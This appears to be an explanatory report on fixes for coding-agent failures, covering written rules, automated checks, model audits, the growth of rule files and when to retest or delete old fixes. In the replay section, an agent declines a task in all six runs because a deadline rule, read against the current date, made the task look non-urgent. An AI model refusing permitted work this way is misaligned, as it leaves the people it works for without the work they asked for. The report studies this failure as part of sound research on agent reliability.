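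The record contains 118 failures, nearly all between 4 September and 15 October 2026. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi responded to 23 of them with a written rule and to 38 with executable code, such as a check that rejects a faulty change. In the other 57 cases, the only fix was to correct the document or record that contained the mistake.

The same kind of failure came back after 39 of the fixes and did not come back after eight. The other 71 outcomes are unknown, 53 because fewer than seven days had passed since the fix and 18 because the records contained no evidence either way. Depending on these unknown cases, the true recurrence rate could be anywhere from 33% to 93%. The rate among the 47 known outcomes is 83%, but this is biased towards failure because a recurrence counted as soon as it happened, while a fix counted as successful only after at least seven days. The published counts group recurrences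 by kind of failure, not by kind of fix, so it is unclear from them whether checks lasted better than written rules.

In the largest group, 48 failures, documentation had become outdated when something else changed. Of these, 35 were found in a single day of thorough auditing, so the group's size partly reflects how hard Hassanzadeh Aliabadi looked. Each new check stopped one form of the problem, but another form appeared within one to nine days. After a check was added for files that have to change together, the next failures were wrong totals, and then references to scripts by their old names.

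Some fixes caused new problems. A program meant to block destructive commands also blocked a harmless edit that quoted one, and it missed a real destructive command written slightly differently. Another program, added to keep copies of the files up to date, sometimes caused conflicts while agents were working.

### Replaying a failure with and without its fix

A failure might stop recurring even without a fix, so a record of recurrences can't show whether the fix prevented anything. To test this, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five past failures, each in two copies of the files, one from just before the fix and one with only that fix added. Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted the original task three times in each copy. Both copies had the same neutral entry in their change history, so the agent couldn't use the history to tell which copy it was in.

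| Past failure | Fix | Failures without the fix | Failures with the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving old totals in the documentation after adding a file | Automatic check | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoting a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Using a long dash in a cover letter | Automatic check | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Erasing unsaved notes with a destructive command | Automatic block | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
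| Greatly overestimating how long a task would take | Written rule | No result | No result |

The agent completed four of the five tasks, and in three of those the failure did not occur even without the fix. The fourth was the task with outdated totals, where every run without the check left at least one wrong number. When the check was used, it rejected the agent's first attempt and listed the faulty lines, and the agent corrected them. With so few runs, even this difference is not statistically significant (one-sided *p* = 0.10).

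The fifth task failed because a different rule told agents to put off non-essential work when a deadline was close. The agent read the computer's current date, which made old deadlines look urgent, so it declined the task in all six runs. A good replay therefore has to restore the original date as well as the files.

Of the three tasks without failures, only the reversed-decision task tested whether a written rule was still necessary. In the cover-letter task, a written ban on long dashes remained in both copies, so the test concerned only the check. In the notes task, the agent never tried the destructive command, so the block was never triggered. In the reversed-decision task, the agent read the latest entry first with or without the rule. Three successes without the rule are weak evidence, since an agent that failed 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of three successes in a row.

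Hassanzadeh Aliabadi also ran two of the tasks on other models. The older models, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, used a long dash in 2 of 12 letters, while Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash used none in 12. One of the two letters with a dash came from a run with the check, which rejected the letter until the agent removed the dash. Sonnet 4.5 gave time estimates at least double the real time in two of three runs with the written rule about estimates, and in two of three without it.

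These results fit the idea that newer models no longer need some old fixes, but a difference of two letters could easily be due to chance. The main replay also did not compare a model with its direct successor, because the original failures involved Claude Opus models and a different agent tool.

### Written rules, checks and audits

Other studies also found that coding agents often break written rules. In *Harness-IF* (2026), agents broke the rule in 23.8% of cases where it required something and 20.8% where it prohibited or limited something. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi cites ContextCov, a system that turned written instructions into executable checks and raised compliance from 67.0% to 88.3%.

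*Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (2026) reports a better result for written rules, with none of the mistakes they covered coming back in 11 recorded working sessions. But nobody ran the same sessions without the rules, and the replay showed that some mistakes don't come back even without a fix.

Checks work best for facts that a program can test exactly, such as a total or a forbidden character. As with the compiled rules at SF Express, a program can enforce only what someone has put into code. For everything else, Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had a model audit the documentation once a month, and tested how many of 47 statements known to be outdated and 20 planted errors it found.

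| Model | Outdated statements found per run | Planted errors found per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

The best model found about half of the outdated statements in a single run and 64% over three runs combined. All nine runs missed the same 12 statements. At least 93% of the findings in every run were correct, so an audit is useful for finding errors, but it misses too many to show that none remain. The models did best when a statement contradicted another current file and worse when only the change history could reveal the error.

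The planted errors were much easier to find, so a test that used only those would have made the audit look better than it was. Even the 50% may be too high, because an earlier model audit had already found 22 of the 47 statements.

### Why rule files keep growing

In the case study, the main rule file grew from 916 words to 3,543 in two weeks. A size limit then cut the file by more than half, but much of the text moved into other files. Even after a manual clean-up, the total rule text had tripled by the end of the six weeks.

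The same thing happens in other projects. *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 software projects. On average, the number of instructions in a file more than tripled over its lifetime. People rarely removed instructions one at a time. About two-thirds of the removed instructions were lost in rewrites that cut at least three-quarters of a file, after which the file began to grow again.

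The older an instruction was, the less likely anyone was to delete it. If people mainly removed outdated instructions, older ones should be deleted more often. Chakrabarti argues that people forget why they added an instruction and then don't dare to remove it. Testing each instruction separately doesn't fully solve this. If two instructions both tell a chatbot to ask about pregnancy, deleting either one changes nothing, so each looks unnecessary, but deleting both brings the failure back. The median file has 39 instructions, which makes about 550 billion possible combinations to test.

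Chakrabarti's remedy is to attach a note to each instruction, recording the failure that prompted it, the suspected cause and whether the instruction worked. The model that maintains the prompt reads these notes, but the target model doesn't. In an experiment with hidden requirements, the maintaining model received only vague complaints about failures. After 51 rounds, prompts without notes had about three times as many instructions as a reference prompt, while prompts with notes had only 1.4% more than the reference. Both kinds met only 44% of the requirements.

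A stronger proposing model may make the problem worse. Without notes, prompts maintained by Claude Haiku 4.5 ended up 1.7 times as long as the reference, and those maintained by Claude Opus 5 were 6.7 times as long. Notes helped Opus 5 most, making its prompts much shorter and raising the share of requirements met by 8 points.

Developers also seem to add more rules than they remove. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 99 practitioners, of whom 71 had an AI tool draft their rules and then refined them. In the survey, 78% gave correcting the AI's errors as a reason for changing existing rules. But of the 511 rule changes the researchers classified in public projects, only 32 were made to correct the AI's errors, and 22 of those added a new rule. Nine changes removed rules because they were obsolete or redundant.

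Cai and colleagues think developers find errors memorable because they are frustrating. The two figures also measure different things. The survey counted developers, who could choose several reasons, so one who had corrected a single error and made fifty other changes could still choose error correction.

### Whether the accumulated rules help

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested four coding agents with and without instruction files. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, files written by the projects' developers raised the success rate by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and files written by models lowered it by 2 points. Neither change was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'. The model-written files raised costs by more than 20%, and files from stronger models were not consistently better.

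The agents generally followed the instructions. They used one software tool 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which helps explain the extra cost.

A second experiment, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), also found no improvement in correctness, and its data ruled out gains larger than about 10 to 15 points. One way of supplying the files did reduce unnecessary test runs. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an average near zero can have several causes, including helpful and harmful effects that cancel out. Both experiments tested whole files, so a particular rule in a file may still have prevented a particular mistake.

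Other evidence looks more favourable. In the survey by Cai and colleagues, 80% of practitioners said that maintaining rules had improved quality. The researchers also checked the projects' files against 160 rules, before and after each rule changed. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. It peaked at the change itself, then fell to about 65% within five further changes. The researchers don't claim that the rules caused the rise, because developers may have corrected the files by hand at the same time.

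The results conflict less than they seem to, because each kind of study answers a different question.

| Kind of study | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Case study, such as the six-week record | What happened after each fix, and why someone made it | How common the pattern is elsewhere |
| Survey of repositories, such as Chakrabarti's | How rules change across many projects | Whether a rule changed an agent's behaviour |
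| Questionnaire, such as that of Cai and colleagues | What developers intend and remember | How often they do it, or whether it works |
| Controlled test, such as that of Gloaguen and colleagues | Whether adding or removing the text changes a measured result | Effects on anything the test doesn't measure |

A file might not help an agent pass more tests but still make it follow a project's naming conventions, which a developer might reasonably call better quality. The replay in the case study is also a controlled test, and it comes closest to showing whether a particular fix is still needed, but it covers only five failures in one person's files.

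### Automated changes that overfit or break old behaviour

Some systems have a model read records of failures and then rewrite the whole scaffold. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested one such system on command-line tasks. On 34 held-out tasks, average success across three models was 63.2% both before and after the changes. In another test, the agents couldn't see whether they had passed. Making five attempts and having the model pick the best raised success from 68.2% to 72.3%, while rewriting the scaffold with a similar budget lowered it to 67.4%.

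Rewriting helped much more in unfamiliar games, where it raised Claude Opus 4.8's average score from 43.3 to 77.5. The agent adapted its scaffold separately to each game while playing it, so although the result shows that a model can repair its approach to its current task, it doesn't show whether the repair will help with the next one.

Two other experiments suggest that gains shrink as tasks become less similar to those used to develop the changes. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), changes developed on three tasks raised the score by 0.12 on those tasks and 0.06 on related ones, with no clear gain on unrelated ones. The gain was 0.03 with another model, which fits the uneven transfer of prompts between models described earlier. *TransHarness* (2026) reports that an automated method improved results on the development tasks but lowered them on a new benchmark.

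A change can also undo earlier fixes. Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026) call this *harness-level forgetting* in *Harness Continual Learning*. They accept a change only if it improves the current task and breaks no more than a set number of previously solved cases. They varied this limit while an agent learned four text tasks in turn.

| Solved cases that a change may break | Final average accuracy | Average loss on earlier tasks |
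|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.3% | 0.4 points |
| 1 | 63.5% | 1.2 points |
| 3 | 62.0% | 2.0 points |
| No limit | 60.1% | 3.5 points |

Forgetting increased as the limit on breakages rose, but the strictest limit did not give the best accuracy, presumably because it also rejected some useful changes. The best limit depends on the setting. In a similar experiment with a newer model, accuracy was 76.1% with no limit and 70.7% with no breakages allowed, and there was little forgetting either way.

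A gate like this can stop a new fix from damaging old behaviour, but it doesn't show which old fixes have become unnecessary. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi knew of no automated system that tests whether old fixes are still needed after the model changes.

### When to retest and delete a fix

The obvious time to retest a fix is when the model changes, and preparing for that takes little work while the fix is new. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi recommends recording which model needed the rule and setting a date to retest it. If the developer also has Chakrabarti's note on the reason for the rule and a copy of the case that prompted it, they have everything they need to replay the case.

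The developer can then run that case on the new model with and without the rule. If the failure occurs only without the rule, the rule is still needed. If it occurs both ways, as with Sonnet 4.5's time estimates, the rule isn't working, and a check or different wording may do better. If it doesn't occur either way, the developer can consider deleting the rule, provided the runs reached the point where the mistake was possible. Rules that cover the same fault need testing together as well as separately.

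The number of runs should depend on how much harm the failure could do. Three runs may be enough for a rule about punctuation. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's 30 main runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, or 12 cents each. At that price, the 59 failure-free runs needed to rule out a failure rate above 5% would cost about $7. Some of the runs should use different wording, because repeating one case 59 times reveals little about other cases.

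It is usually better to delete written rules than checks, because the target model has to process the rules in every session. A check takes up no space in the prompt, and keeping one that hasn't fired does little harm unless it starts to block legitimate work.

Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that automated pruning leave safety-relevant instructions alone. The clinic's new model might ask about pregnancy in every replay, even without the instruction. The clinic should still keep the instruction, because one sentence adds very little to the prompt and no set of old transcripts covers every way a patient might ask for isotretinoin.
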